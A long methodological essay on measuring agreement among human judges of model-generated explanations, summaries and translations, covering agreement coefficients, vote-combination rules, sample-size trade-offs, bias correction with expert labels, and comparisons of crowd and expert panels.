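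Workers agreed far more often on whether GPT-3's explanations for the commonsense questions were grammatical than on whether CoS-E's were, yet alpha was far lower for GPT-3, at −0.01. That value is consistent with about eight noes among 750 answers, each about a different explanation. If two of those noes had been about the same explanation, alpha would have been about 0.12, and with three such pairs it would have been 0.37. GPT-3's other set of explanations got almost as many yeses but had an alpha of 0.39, which shows how much a handful of answers can matter.

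Workers agreed about as often as they would by chance on whether GPT-3's explanations added new information, and on e-SNLI they agreed even less often. Yes and no were almost equally common, so lopsided answers can't explain these low figures. Random clicking would push alpha towards zero, but not this far below it. A clearly negative alpha suggests that some workers habitually said yes and others no. They may have disagreed about what counts as new, such as whether a rephrased fact does, although a few workers who always clicked yes would have a similar effect.

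Wiegreffe and colleagues also calculated one alpha for all seven criteria together. For GPT-3's commonsense explanations it was 0.38, higher than the separate alphas for six of the seven criteria. Pooling raises alpha because workers answer yes for grammar more often than for new information, and this shared pattern counts as agreement even though it doesn't help distinguish one explanation from another.

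ACORN's figures show that lopsided answers don't always lower alpha. The majority called 93% of the explanations related to the question, 84% factual and 72% well-written. Relatedness had the most lopsided answers of the three but also the highest alpha, at 0.655, compared with 0.399 for whether an explanation is factual and 0.365 for whether it is well-written.

Brassard and colleagues' tables suggest that workers gave their noes to the same explanations because the few unrelated ones were obvious. More than three quarters of the explanations that the majority called unrelated came from CoS-E or its polished version, where many explanations have no visible connection to the question. Whether a clumsy sentence counts as well-written is much more debatable.

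The alpha of 0.655 therefore describes a mixture of collections. Workers called nearly all the GPT-3.5 explanations related, so that group had hardly any "no" answers for them to agree on. A high alpha on a mixed set shows that workers can spot very bad explanations, but comparing two good models requires them to notice smaller differences.

*Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives* provides a more recent case, though with stories instead of explanations. Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025) had language models assemble stories largely from passages in human-written books. Three freelancers judged 30 of these stories by answering three two-option questions about each. The table compares the number of stories on which they split with the number that shuffled answers would produce:

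| Question | More common answer | Stories with a split | Splits expected by chance | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it relevant to the prompt? | about 92% | 7 | 7.3 | 0.040 |
| Is it coherent? | 71% | 15 | 18.5 | 0.189 |
| Did a person or an AI write it? | 61% | 23 | 21.4 | −0.075 |

Pham and colleagues attribute the low kappas to lopsided answers and cite higher raw agreement, with 92%, 83% and 74% of answers matching the majority. But when three people choose between two options, at least two always agree, so that figure can't fall below 67%. Lopsided answers do explain the low kappa on relevance, but not the one on authorship, where the answers were fairly balanced and the freelancers split on 23 of 30 stories. The question may have contributed to the disagreement, since it has no clear answer for a story that combines human and machine writing.

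### Careless workers or different opinions?

Low agreement is commonly taken to mean either that workers were careless or confused, or that they read carefully and disagreed. Wiegreffe and colleagues relied on both interpretations. They described their low to moderate alphas as a sign that the task is subjective, but they also removed workers whose answers substantially lowered alpha. Brassard and colleagues argue that disagreement isn't necessarily noise, because it can reflect differences of opinion. This argument is more convincing for judgments of sufficiency than for plain questions of fact.

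Agreement figures alone can't show whether workers disagree because they make mistakes or because they hold different opinions, since both can produce the same number. Suppose two workers agree on 82 of 100 explanations. They may share the same standard and each make random mistakes on 10% of their answers, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Or they may make no mistakes and hold different opinions about 18 explanations.

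Showing workers the same explanations again two weeks later could help determine whether they disagree because they slip at random or because they hold different firm opinions. Workers who slip at random would match their own earlier answers only 82% of the time, no more often than they match each other, while workers with firm opinions would match their own answers every time. The gap has to be long enough for workers to forget their first answers.

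Workers can answer consistently and still be wrong. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Correlation* that random errors change when people repeat a task but systematic errors don't, and that agreement measures aren't designed to detect systematic errors. A worker who misunderstood the question, or who always clicks yes, would agree perfectly with their own earlier answers.

Written reasons can reveal some of these misunderstandings. For example, they can show whether a worker who called the "mostly oxygen" explanation accurate overlooked the slip or tolerated it. If the worker writes "clear and easy to follow", they were judging fluency instead of accuracy. Reasons are imperfect evidence, because people can invent them after choosing an answer.

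Researchers can also compare agreement on test items with agreement on the real explanations. If workers nearly always get the obvious test items right but split on the real explanations, carelessness is an unlikely cause of the split. They may still lack the knowledge to judge the explanations, so the test should include some harder items with undisputed answers.

Agreement can vary widely across items in the same dataset. Elangovan and colleagues examined a dataset in which five people labeled how pairs of sentences relate. Alpha was 0.70 overall, but all five agreed on 58% of the pairs, while alpha was only 0.04 on the most contested 16%. That low figure partly results from selecting the contested pairs. Giving the contested items to new people is a fairer check. If they also disagree, the items or the instructions are probably ambiguous, but if they agree, the first group was probably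 careless.

### What to report

A study should report four figures for each criterion: percentage agreement, the share of yes answers, a chance-corrected coefficient and an interval that shows how uncertain the coefficient is. Menzner and Leidner add that researchers should choose the coefficient before they see the results, so that they can't pick the most flattering one. *Whose Safety?* (2026), in which two language models labeled research papers, is a good example of fuller reporting. It gives percentage agreement, kappa and AC1 for each label, with intervals. Kappa was undefined for a group of papers that all had the same label by design, so the study reports the other two figures for that group.

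Researchers often calculate the confidence interval for an agreement coefficient by bootstrapping. From 100 explanations, they draw 100 at random, allowing repeats and keeping each explanation's answers together, and calculate the coefficient. They repeat this perhaps 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In the balanced case, the range for kappa is roughly 0.68 to 0.92.

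In the lopsided case, bootstrapping gives a misleadingly narrow range just below zero. The original answers contain no shared "no", so the resamples can't contain one either, yet a single shared "no" in a new sample could raise kappa to 0.16. Zec and colleagues used a different method, and their interval for the kappa of 0.042 covered the entire scale from −1 to 1. When one answer is rare, the study should also state how often workers gave it and how often they gave it to the same explanation.

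When researchers calculate agreement on the model's own explanations, they should leave out any explanations in the batch that are known to fail. Annotators agree on "no" for obvious failures, which raises alpha, as probably happened with the CoS-E explanations in ACORN.

It is better to report agreement without verbal labels. Many papers call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", following a scale by Landis and Koch. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the scale's boundaries are arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the scale to AC1, because AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable. A report on the lopsided case could instead read: "The judges agreed on 90 of 100 explanations, and 95% of their answers were yes. Alpha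 was −0.05. Each judge said no five times, never about the same explanation."

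## How many answers are needed, and how should they be combined?

When workers disagree about an explanation, researchers usually go with the majority. This works well if each worker is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one worker's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose each of three workers is right with probability p. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. So:

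probability that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 0.8, this comes to 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%. The same reasoning gives 94.2% for five workers.

Majority voting reduces accuracy when most workers are wrong. If only 40% of workers would notice a subtle error in an explanation, a majority vote catches it 35.2% of the time with three workers and 31.7% with five, and the rate keeps falling with each extra pair.

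### Shared misconceptions

An average accuracy of 80% can come from a mixture of easy and hard explanations. Workers might be right 90% of the time on four fifths of the explanations and 40% of the time on the rest, perhaps because many people share a false belief about wavelengths. Their mistakes are then not independent across the whole set. Each worker is wrong 20% of the time overall, but if one worker has misjudged an explanation, it is probably a hard one, and the next worker has a 40% chance of misjudging it too.

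Three such workers reach the right verdict 84.8% of the time instead of 89.6%, and five do so 85.7% of the time. Larger groups do slightly worse, and a huge crowd falls back to 80% because it gets every easy explanation right and every hard one wrong. Dorner and Hardt (2024) point out in *Don't Label Twice* that voting gains nothing in the extreme case where everyone gets the same items right and the same items wrong. Researchers who suspect a shared misconception should spend their money on better-informed workers or a list of facts to check, since more votes won't remove it.

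### Majority or unanimity?

The rule for combining votes can matter more than the number of voters. As the first section described, 46.3% of GPT-3's explanations for commonsense questions were acceptable to all three workers and 77.9% to at least two. For the sentence-pair task, Wiegreffe and colleagues report 31.5% and 51.0%. These figures cover only the model's first-choice explanations. The researchers also had GPT-3 write four alternatives for each item, with some randomness in the choice of words, and they published how many votes the resulting 1,250 test explanations per task received. From those counts, anyone can apply other rules:

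| An explanation passes if | Commonsense questions | Sentence pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three workers accept it | 31.8% | 14.5% |
| At least two accept it | 58.0% | 27.8% |
| At least one accepts it | 76.2% | 45.8% |

Wiegreffe and colleagues preferred unanimity because they wanted explanations that many different users would find acceptable. That is a reasonable standard for acceptability, which is partly a matter of opinion. When the question has a right answer, the best rule depends on which mistakes workers make. The next table assumes that each worker approves 90% of correct explanations and 40% of incorrect ones, with independent mistakes:

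| Rule | Correct explanations that pass | Incorrect explanations that pass | Reported share if 70% are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One worker decides | 90% | 40% | 75% |
| All three must approve | 73% | 6% | 53% |
| At least two must approve | 97% | 35% | 79% |
| At least one must approve | 99.9% | 78% | 93% |

The majority vote misjudges fewer explanations than a single worker (13% against 19%), yet its approval rate of 79% is further from the true 70% than the single worker's 75%. For every 100 explanations, a single worker wrongly rejects 7 and wrongly approves 12, so many of the mistakes cancel out in the total. Voting reduces the wrong rejections to 2 but the wrong approvals only to 11, so fewer mistakes cancel out.

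Unanimity gives a worse estimate of the overall share of correct explanations than any rule except "at least one", but it is good for selecting individual explanations. About 96% of those that pass are correct, compared with 87% under majority voting. A researcher who wants to show explanations to students, or train a model on them, might accept losing some good ones in exchange for fewer errors. Unanimity also gets stricter as the group grows, so "all workers agreed" is hard to interpret unless the study reports how many workers there were.

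Ties also need a rule, and they can occur even with five raters if there are more than two options. Brassard and colleagues gave tied explanations the better of the tied labels, which raises scores slightly. They also checked how well labels from smaller groups of the same five raters matched the majority label of all five. The average correlation was 0.91 for groups of four and 0.89 for groups of three. Some of that agreement is automatic because the smaller groups' answers also count towards the five-rater majority, and the correlations don't measure whether the five raters were right.

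### Weighting workers by their estimated accuracy

A majority vote counts a careful worker the same as a careless one. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates each worker's error rates and the true answers together, without an answer key. For a yes-or-no question it works like this:

1. Make a first guess at each explanation's true answer, usually from the share of workers who said yes.
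2. Treat these guesses as the truth, and calculate how often each worker says yes to correct explanations and no to incorrect ones. Also calculate the share of explanations that are correct.
3. Use those rates to work out a new probability that each explanation is correct, giving more weight to the workers whose answers are more informative.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

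Step 3 can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose the current estimate is that 70% of explanations are correct, and that workers A, B and C each approve 90% of the correct ones. A rejects 90% of the incorrect ones, but B and C each reject only 30%. For one explanation, A says no while B and C say yes. The probability that an explanation is correct and gets these three answers is 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.057. The probability that it is incorrect and gets them is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.132. Dividing the first probability by the sum of the two gives a 30% chance that the explanation is correct, even though two of the three workers approved it.

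The method estimates each worker's reliability separately for yes and no answers, so it can use answers from someone who approves nearly everything. It gives a lot of weight to that person's rare "no" and very little to their "yes".

Its weakness is that it estimates workers' accuracy only from patterns of agreement. It assumes that workers' mistakes are independent given the true answer, and a shared misconception violates that assumption. If four workers believe that blue light has a longer wavelength and a fifth knows that it has a shorter one, the method will probably rate the four as reliable and the fifth as unreliable. It may then give the fifth worker's answers less weight on other explanations too. Majority voting would also get the wavelength question wrong, but that error wouldn't affect how it weights answers about other explanations.

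The method also needs enough answers from each worker. In one of Wiegreffe and colleagues' collections, the median worker completed seven tasks, far too few to estimate two error rates. If nearly all explanations are correct, even a worker who completes many tasks sees hardly any incorrect ones, so the estimated rate of catching errors is mostly noise. The method can't work if each explanation gets only one answer, because there is no agreement to learn from. Khashabi and colleagues had this problem with GENIE, so they judged workers by hidden test questions instead. Researchers can make the method more reliable by including some explanations with expert verdicts and treating those verdicts as known from the start.

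### Three answers on each explanation, or one answer on three times as many?

A researcher who can pay for 750 answers can collect three on each of 250 explanations or one on each of 750. The second option is nearly always better for estimating the overall share of yes answers.

The estimate varies by chance for two reasons: which explanations are in the sample, and which workers happen to judge them. Give each explanation its own approval rate, meaning the share of all eligible workers who would say yes to it. Let B be the variance of these rates between explanations, and let W be the average variance of a single answer around its explanation's rate. With N explanations and k answers on each, from workers who answer independently:

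variance of the yes rate = B / N + W / (N × k)

Adding explanations reduces both terms, while adding answers per explanation reduces only the term with W. With a fixed budget of T answers (N × k = T), the variance is (k × B + W) / T, which is smallest when k is 1.

For a yes rate of 80%, B and W add up to 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The split between them depends on how much workers agree. Wiegreffe and colleagues' workers reached an alpha of 0.40 on the acceptability of GPT-3's explanations, which corresponds to B being about 40% of the total. With that split, the 95% margin of error is 2.9 percentage points with one answer on each of 750 explanations, and 3.8 points with three answers on each of 250. One answer on each of about 417 explanations would be as precise as the 750 grouped answers.

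This agrees with Khashabi and colleagues' finding, mentioned earlier, that collecting one rating on each of many answers gave more stable scores than collecting three on each of fewer answers. They simulated the two designs by repeatedly drawing a third of their ratings, taking either all three ratings for a random third of the answers or one random rating for every answer. The advantage held whether workers had two options or five, and whether the researchers averaged the ratings or took the majority.

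*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* has a similar result for professional translators. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated many small studies from nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations, and checked whether a repeat of each study would rank the translation systems the same way. Studies with one rating per item were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. The researchers warn that this may not hold for non-experts, whose answers are noisier. Giving the same rater every system's output for a given input also helped, because a strict rater is then strict with every system. For English to German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning outputs freely.

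Dorner and Hardt prove a more general version for comparisons between two classifiers, programs that sort items into two categories. With a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better classifier. They checked smaller budgets by calculating nearly five billion cases. Intuitively, a majority vote of three labels per item can enlarge the measured gap between the classifiers by a factor of at most 1.5, while using three times as many items shrinks the random error by a factor of √3, about 1.73. The result can fail if labelling mistakes favour the worse classifier or if new items are expensive, though a new generated explanation costs almost nothing.

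*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowd workers to test descriptions of what individual neurons in a network respond to. When the method for combining answers started with a guess from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, one rater per input was the best use of most budgets. Without that guess, two raters were better. The researchers used two raters per input.

Researchers still need several answers per explanation in some situations. They can't measure agreement without them, although a subset of perhaps 100 explanations is enough for a rough figure. A study with only 60 explanations has no others to collect answers on, and a single noisy vote is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a particular explanation. But repeated answers may add little if the verdicts will only train software. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a filter to pick out acceptable explanations, once on the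 combined votes of three workers and once on a single randomly chosen vote per explanation. Combined votes sometimes gave better results, but the researchers doubted that the gain justified collecting three times as many answers.

A study of how opinions vary needs many more answers per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, report simulations based on ratings of toxic comments, offensive text and chatbot safety. Adding items usually helped more than adding raters when the aim was to match the majority's verdict, but capturing the range of opinion often took more than ten raters per item. A study of whether readers find an explanation clear may need to capture that range, since approval rates of 55% and 95% produce the same majority verdict.

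### How precise is a yes rate?

Suppose a study has one verdict on each of 250 explanations, and 80% are yes. The standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 250, or 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the result is 80% plus or minus 5 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many explanations.

If two systems are each judged on 250 explanations, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 7 points, so 80% against 75% is weak evidence that one is better. The margin shrinks if both systems explain the same answers, because a hard question then affects both.

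These calculations assume that verdicts are independent, but they aren't when the same workers judge many explanations. A lenient worker who judges 25 explanations biases all 25 verdicts in the same direction. Survey statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of answers per worker and r is the correlation between answers from the same worker.

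For example, at an average yes rate of 80%, even an r of 0.05 means that workers' personal yes rates typically differ from the average by about 9 points. If ten workers judge 25 explanations each, the variance is 2.2 times as large as it would be if r were zero, and the margin grows from 5 points to 7. If the work is divided unevenly, with one person judging 125 explanations and 25 others judging five each, the margin is about 10 points.

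In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how the grouping of answers by rater affects the number needed to compare simulated models. In one dataset, groups of raters had each judged a batch of 20 social media comments. When the researchers ignored this grouping, 500 answers seemed enough to detect a difference on most of their measures. When they accounted for it, five of the eight measures required 2,500. Their simulations resampled raters as well as items, and other researchers can also resample raters when they bootstrap. In a study with one answer per explanation, they can repeatedly draw workers at random, include all of each worker's answers, and recalculate the yes rate.

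### Correcting the rate with expert labels

A confidence interval of this kind accounts only for sampling error. If workers overlook most errors, a larger study will narrow the interval around the wrong value. Researchers can estimate this bias by having experts judge a small sample of the same explanations. The comparison gives the workers' sensitivity, the share of correct explanations they call correct, and their specificity, the share of incorrect ones they call incorrect.

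Workers say yes to some correct explanations and some incorrect ones, so:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose workers call 85% of a model's explanations correct, and their sensitivity is 0.95 and their specificity 0.40. These rates are illustrative; a later section gives measured ones. The true share of correct explanations is (0.85 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.35, or about 71%. In a set of 1,000 explanations, 714 would be correct and 286 incorrect. Workers would approve 679 of the correct ones and 171 of the incorrect ones, for a total of 850.

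The same workers also make systems look more alike than they are. The observed gap is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.35 here, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 3.5. Distinguishing a 3.5-point gap from chance would take about 870 explanations from each system, compared with about 170 for the full 10-point gap if the judges were perfect.

The correction fixes the average but nearly triples any random error, because it divides by 0.35. With 250 crowd verdicts, the margin of error on the observed 85% is 4.4 points. On the corrected 71% it is nearly 13 points, even if sensitivity and specificity are known exactly, which they rarely are. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that includes the uncertainty in both. If both are estimated from 100 expert-labelled explanations, 71 of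 them correct, the margin grows to about 22 points.

At that point the researcher would do better to use only the experts' verdicts. If the 100 explanations are a random sample, those verdicts give an estimate of 71% with a margin of error of only 9 points. The correction is worthwhile when workers are fairly accurate and judge far more explanations than the experts can. With a specificity of 0.90 and 2,000 crowd verdicts, a correction based on the same 100 expert verdicts would give a margin of about 6 points.

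Specificity is often poorly estimated, because a good model makes few errors for experts to find. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that a model judge's specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and that three of the four corrected rates were below zero. With the rates in the example above, an observed rate under 60% would give a corrected rate below zero, and one over 95% would give a corrected rate above 100%. An impossible result means that the estimated error rates don't fit the study, or that chance has distorted one of the figures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which applies the formula to language model judges, proposes choosing which items to label so that the interval is narrower.

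The formula works only if the experts' verdicts are right and the labelled explanations represent the rest. Sensitivity and specificity also have to be the same in the main study as in the labelled sample, so researchers can't simply reuse estimates from studies with other workers, another question wording or an easier subject.

Comparing systems also requires assuming that workers judge both systems' explanations equally well. This is doubtful if one system's errors are more persuasive. Suppose 70% of system A's explanations are correct, and workers judge them with the error rates above. Only 65% of system B's are correct, but its errors are more persuasive, so the workers' specificity for them is 0.30. Workers then approve 84.5% of A's explanations and 86.3% of B's. If the researcher corrects both figures using the error rates for A, the estimates are 70% for A and 75% for B. The correction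 increases B's false lead from about 2 percentage points to 5.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data, where language model judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates confidently ranked the worse model higher. Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model, and treating every corrected figure with caution when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is low. The same arithmetic applies to crowd workers.

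Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, starts from the experts' rate instead of the crowd's. In the version called PPI++, which Fiedler also tested, the estimate is:

experts' rate on the labelled sample + λ × (crowd's rate on the other explanations − crowd's rate on the labelled sample)

λ controls how much the crowd's answers affect the estimate, and its value is calculated from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible. For example, experts approve 71 of 100 explanations, while workers approve 88 of the same 100 but only 84% of another 250. The workers' lower approval rate on the 250 suggests that the 100 that experts judged were slightly better than the rest. With workers as unreliable as those in the main example, λ would be about 0.4, so the estimate falls from 71% to 69.4%.

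Here the crowd's answers reduce the margin only from about 9 points to 8, because they say so little about correctness. But unreliable workers can't widen it to 22 points, because the weight on their answers, λ, shrinks towards zero as the answers become less informative. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ intervals contained the true difference about as often as they should across the whole range of judge quality. However, the method requires experts to label explanations from every system being compared.

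## How closely do crowd, expert and language-model judgements agree?

To correct a crowd's answers, researchers need expert verdicts on some of the same texts, but few datasets include both. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, audited 13 resources used to validate automatic judges and found that few include separate ratings of the same items by two identifiable panels. The studies that do compare panels mostly cover summaries, translations and conversations rather than explanations, and many use rating scales.

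### Early optimism and an early warning

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) gave Mechanical Turk workers five language tasks that experts had already done when labeling the original research datasets. Ten workers answered each item, and the researchers averaged their ratings or took the majority answer.

| Task | Answer format | Ten workers combined | For comparison |
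| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How strongly does a headline express an emotion? | Number, mostly 0 to 100 | Correlation of 0.69 with experts | 0.60 for a single expert |
| How similar are two words? | 0 to 10 | Correlation of 0.95 with earlier ratings | 0.96 in a previous repeat |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Yes or no | 89.7% match with experts | Experts matched each other on 91% and 96% in different parts of the data |
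| Which of two events came first? | Two options | 94% match with experts | No figure for experts |
| Which meaning of "president" does a text use? | Three options | 99.4% match with experts | 98% for the best software |

Matching one expert at rating emotions took four workers on average. Two were enough for anger and nine for surprise, but ten still fell short for fear. The 7,000 ratings cost $2.00 in total. In another task, workers chose the meaning of "president" in 177 texts, and the majority differed from the expert label on only one. That text was about the Egyptian president's plan to visit Libya. The expert label wrongly said "president" meant the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers chose another answer.

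These results suggest that crowds can be a cheaper substitute for experts, at least on tasks that require little beyond ordinary English. An expert knows hardly more than a worker about the meaning of "president", for example. The two tasks with only two possible answers come closest to yes-or-no evaluation, and on one of them, the combined answers of ten workers still differed from the experts' on about one item in ten. Snow and colleagues then gave more weight to workers who had done well on items with known answers, which raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on that task and 3 on the other, judging the order of events.

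Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, tried a harder task. They took summaries by eight systems from the 2009 Text Analysis Conference, a contest in which, for each of 44 topics, each system condensed ten news articles into 100 words. One of the contest's eight expert judges had scored each summary from 1 to 10 for overall quality and for language. Two Mechanical Turk workers then did the same and also scored the content.

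The panels differed most over a simple baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. Its summaries read well because journalists wrote the sentences, but they did not draw on the other nine articles. Both panels gave the baseline the highest score for language. The experts ranked it sixth of eight for overall quality, while the workers ranked it first. Gillick and Liu conclude that workers had trouble separating content from readability. When they asked workers about content alone, the baseline dropped to fourth, though the scores were close.

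On the seven systems other than the baseline, the workers did better than the paper's title suggests. Their average overall scores put these systems in the experts' order, except for one pair that they scored almost equally (6.15 and 6.19). However, few of the differences in the workers' scores were large enough to rule out chance. Two workers who scored the same summary differed by 2.4 points on average. Differences between workers explained 44% of the variation in their overall scores, while differences between systems explained only 5%. For the experts, the figures were 28% and 13%.

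The workers' task was also unusual because they saw two expert-written reference summaries instead of the ten articles, and the instructions warned that scores far from other workers' average would lead to rejection. That rule rewards workers for guessing the typical score. The researchers rejected the almost 30% of submitted tasks that took under 25 seconds.

The experts were not very consistent either. The contest happened to include 226 pairs of identical summaries, and the same judge gave both copies the same overall score in only 119 pairs (53%).

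Gillick and Liu suggested redesigning the task around the Pyramid method, in which judges check which facts from the reference summaries appear in a new summary. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids* (2019) later proposed a version for crowd workers. The list of required points in the four-question form is a similar check.

### Two panels with almost no correlation

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) compares crowd and expert ratings of 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems for the same 100 news articles. Five Mechanical Turk workers and three experts rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (whether the sentences connect), consistency (whether any statement contradicts the article), fluency (whether each sentence is well formed) and relevance (whether the summary keeps the important content). The experts had a background in summarization research, according to *LLM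 Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026).

Fabbri and colleagues had crowd workers and experts rate the same summaries. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 among the workers and 0.41 among the experts in their first round, so a researcher who looked only at agreement would have preferred the crowd. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 when they rated the summaries again. The correlation between the two panels' average ratings of each summary was close to zero.

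Narayanan reanalysed the ratings and published correlations for each criterion:

| Criterion | Experts' average with workers' average | One expert with the other two | One worker with the other four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The workers' ratings predicted one another well, so the workers can't have been clicking at random. Yet their ratings did not distinguish the 16 systems. Differences between systems explained 0.6% to 1.2% of the variation in the workers' average ratings, when chance alone would produce about 0.9%. For the experts, the figure was 18% to 34%. A study that used only this crowd to find the best system would have been choosing at random, even though its agreement figures looked respectable. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News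 Summarization* (2025) reports a related result for relevance, where experts' rankings of the systems matched one another much better than crowd workers' did.

Nobody has established what the workers' agreement was based on. The source article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in their ratings, which could be because they gave higher ratings to every summary of an interesting article. That leaves most of their agreement unexplained, and length accounted for almost none of it.

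Fabbri and colleagues noticed that workers gave similar ratings on all four criteria, which suggests a halo effect. Narayanan tested whether this could explain the gap between workers and experts. If the workers had rated overall quality four times, their overall averages should have correlated with the experts', but the correlation was only 0.07.

The two panels also worked under different conditions. Both received the same initial instructions, but the workers rated once and alone, while the experts had a second round in which they could see one another's earlier scores. *HaRiM+* (2022) adds that the experts received further instructions between rounds. These differences could explain much of the experts' agreement with each other, but not why the workers' ratings show no differences between the systems, since the workers took no part in the second round. Narayanan leaves the cause open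 and stresses that the results show only that the panels aren't interchangeable, not that either is right.

A clerical error would produce much the same figures. If the workers' ratings had been matched to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the workers would still agree with one another and their ratings would still vary by article, but the differences between systems would disappear. This is only a guess, but it would be surprising if five people read 1,600 summaries and agreed with each other without noticing which systems wrote better. The result is too extreme to treat as typical of crowds until someone repeats it with new workers.

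### Translations, stories and empathy

An early machine translation study, by Callison-Burch in 2009, was also optimistic, and *A Needle in a Haystack* cites it as evidence that Mechanical Turk workers can match expert judgments. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reached a much less favourable conclusion about the crowd ratings in WMT, an annual translation contest. For that study, professional translators used a method called MQM to mark and classify each error in the contest's 2020 Chinese-to-English and English-to-German translations.

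The crowd's ratings correlated poorly with the translators' error counts and ranked the translation systems differently. Many automatic metrics matched the translators' judgements more closely than the crowd's ratings did. Freitag and colleagues argue that this casts doubt on earlier conclusions from crowd ratings, especially for high-quality translations. Crowd workers who can distinguish bad translations from decent ones may still be unable to recognise an excellent one. Ratings of explanations may have the same problem, since current models rarely write the garbled text that made early comparisons easy.

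When professional translators marked individual errors, they found a large gap in quality between human and machine translations. Professional translators who used simpler rating methods missed the gap, as the crowd did, so expertise alone wasn't enough to reveal it. Those who marked errors still disagreed a good deal. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) gives their pairwise agreement as 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, which was better than under simpler methods.

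The evidence on open-ended stories is indirect, because it concerns telling human writing from a model's, which is a different skill from judging quality. Gehrmann and colleagues cite Karpinska and colleagues (2021) as an example of a study that needed experts, in this case English teachers, to make the distinction. They also report that crowd workers in the study by Clark and colleagues tended to base such judgments on a text's form rather than its content, which is consistent with workers overrating the summarization baseline because it read well.

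*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent comparison, and covers 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to be supportive. Three experts, a varying number of crowd workers and three language models answered 21 questions from four research frameworks, on scales of three, five or seven points. The researchers wanted experts with a background in communication because laypeople often miss the finer points of supportive conversation.

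The paper measures agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The median kappa across the 21 questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts. For agreement between the crowd and the experts' median rating, the paper reports 0.33 in one place and 0.20 in another, but its results table supports 0.33. Workers agreed fairly well with the experts on some questions, such as whether a reply expresses warmth or concern (0.70), but hardly at all on others, such as whether it dismisses the other person's feelings (0.12).

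Some of these disagreements were about the basic meaning of a reply. In one conversation, the supporter wrote that everyone wishes things were different. The experts considered this dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as something that happens to everybody. Of four workers, one agreed, one thought it validated the person's emotions, one thought it encouraged the person to say more, and one thought it showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one worker saw validation or understanding, but no two experts disagreed in that way.

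The workers who rated one of the four collections had an hour of training, but their kappa with the experts on whether a reply explores the other person's experience was 0.51, compared with 0.74 to 0.84 between experts. Kumar and colleagues also found that even the crowd's average rating agreed with experts less than experts agreed with each other.

### What carries over from rating scales to yes and no?

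Most of these comparisons used scales: 1 to 10 for the contest summaries, 1 to 5 in *SummEval*, numerical scores for the crowd's ratings of translations, and three to seven points for empathy. Researchers can convert a scale to yes or no by choosing a cut-off, such as counting 4 and 5 as yes. How much of a result still holds after this conversion depends on the kind of disagreement it shows.

If the crowd's ratings barely predict the experts' ratings, yes-or-no answers derived from the two sets will generally match about as often as expected by chance, whatever the cut-off.

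Differences in generosity are less predictable. In the empathy study, workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Suppose workers give a 5 where experts give a 4. The two panels agree if 3 and above counts as yes, but if only 5 counts, the workers say yes and the experts say no. Whether the crowd looks too lenient can therefore depend on the cutoff.

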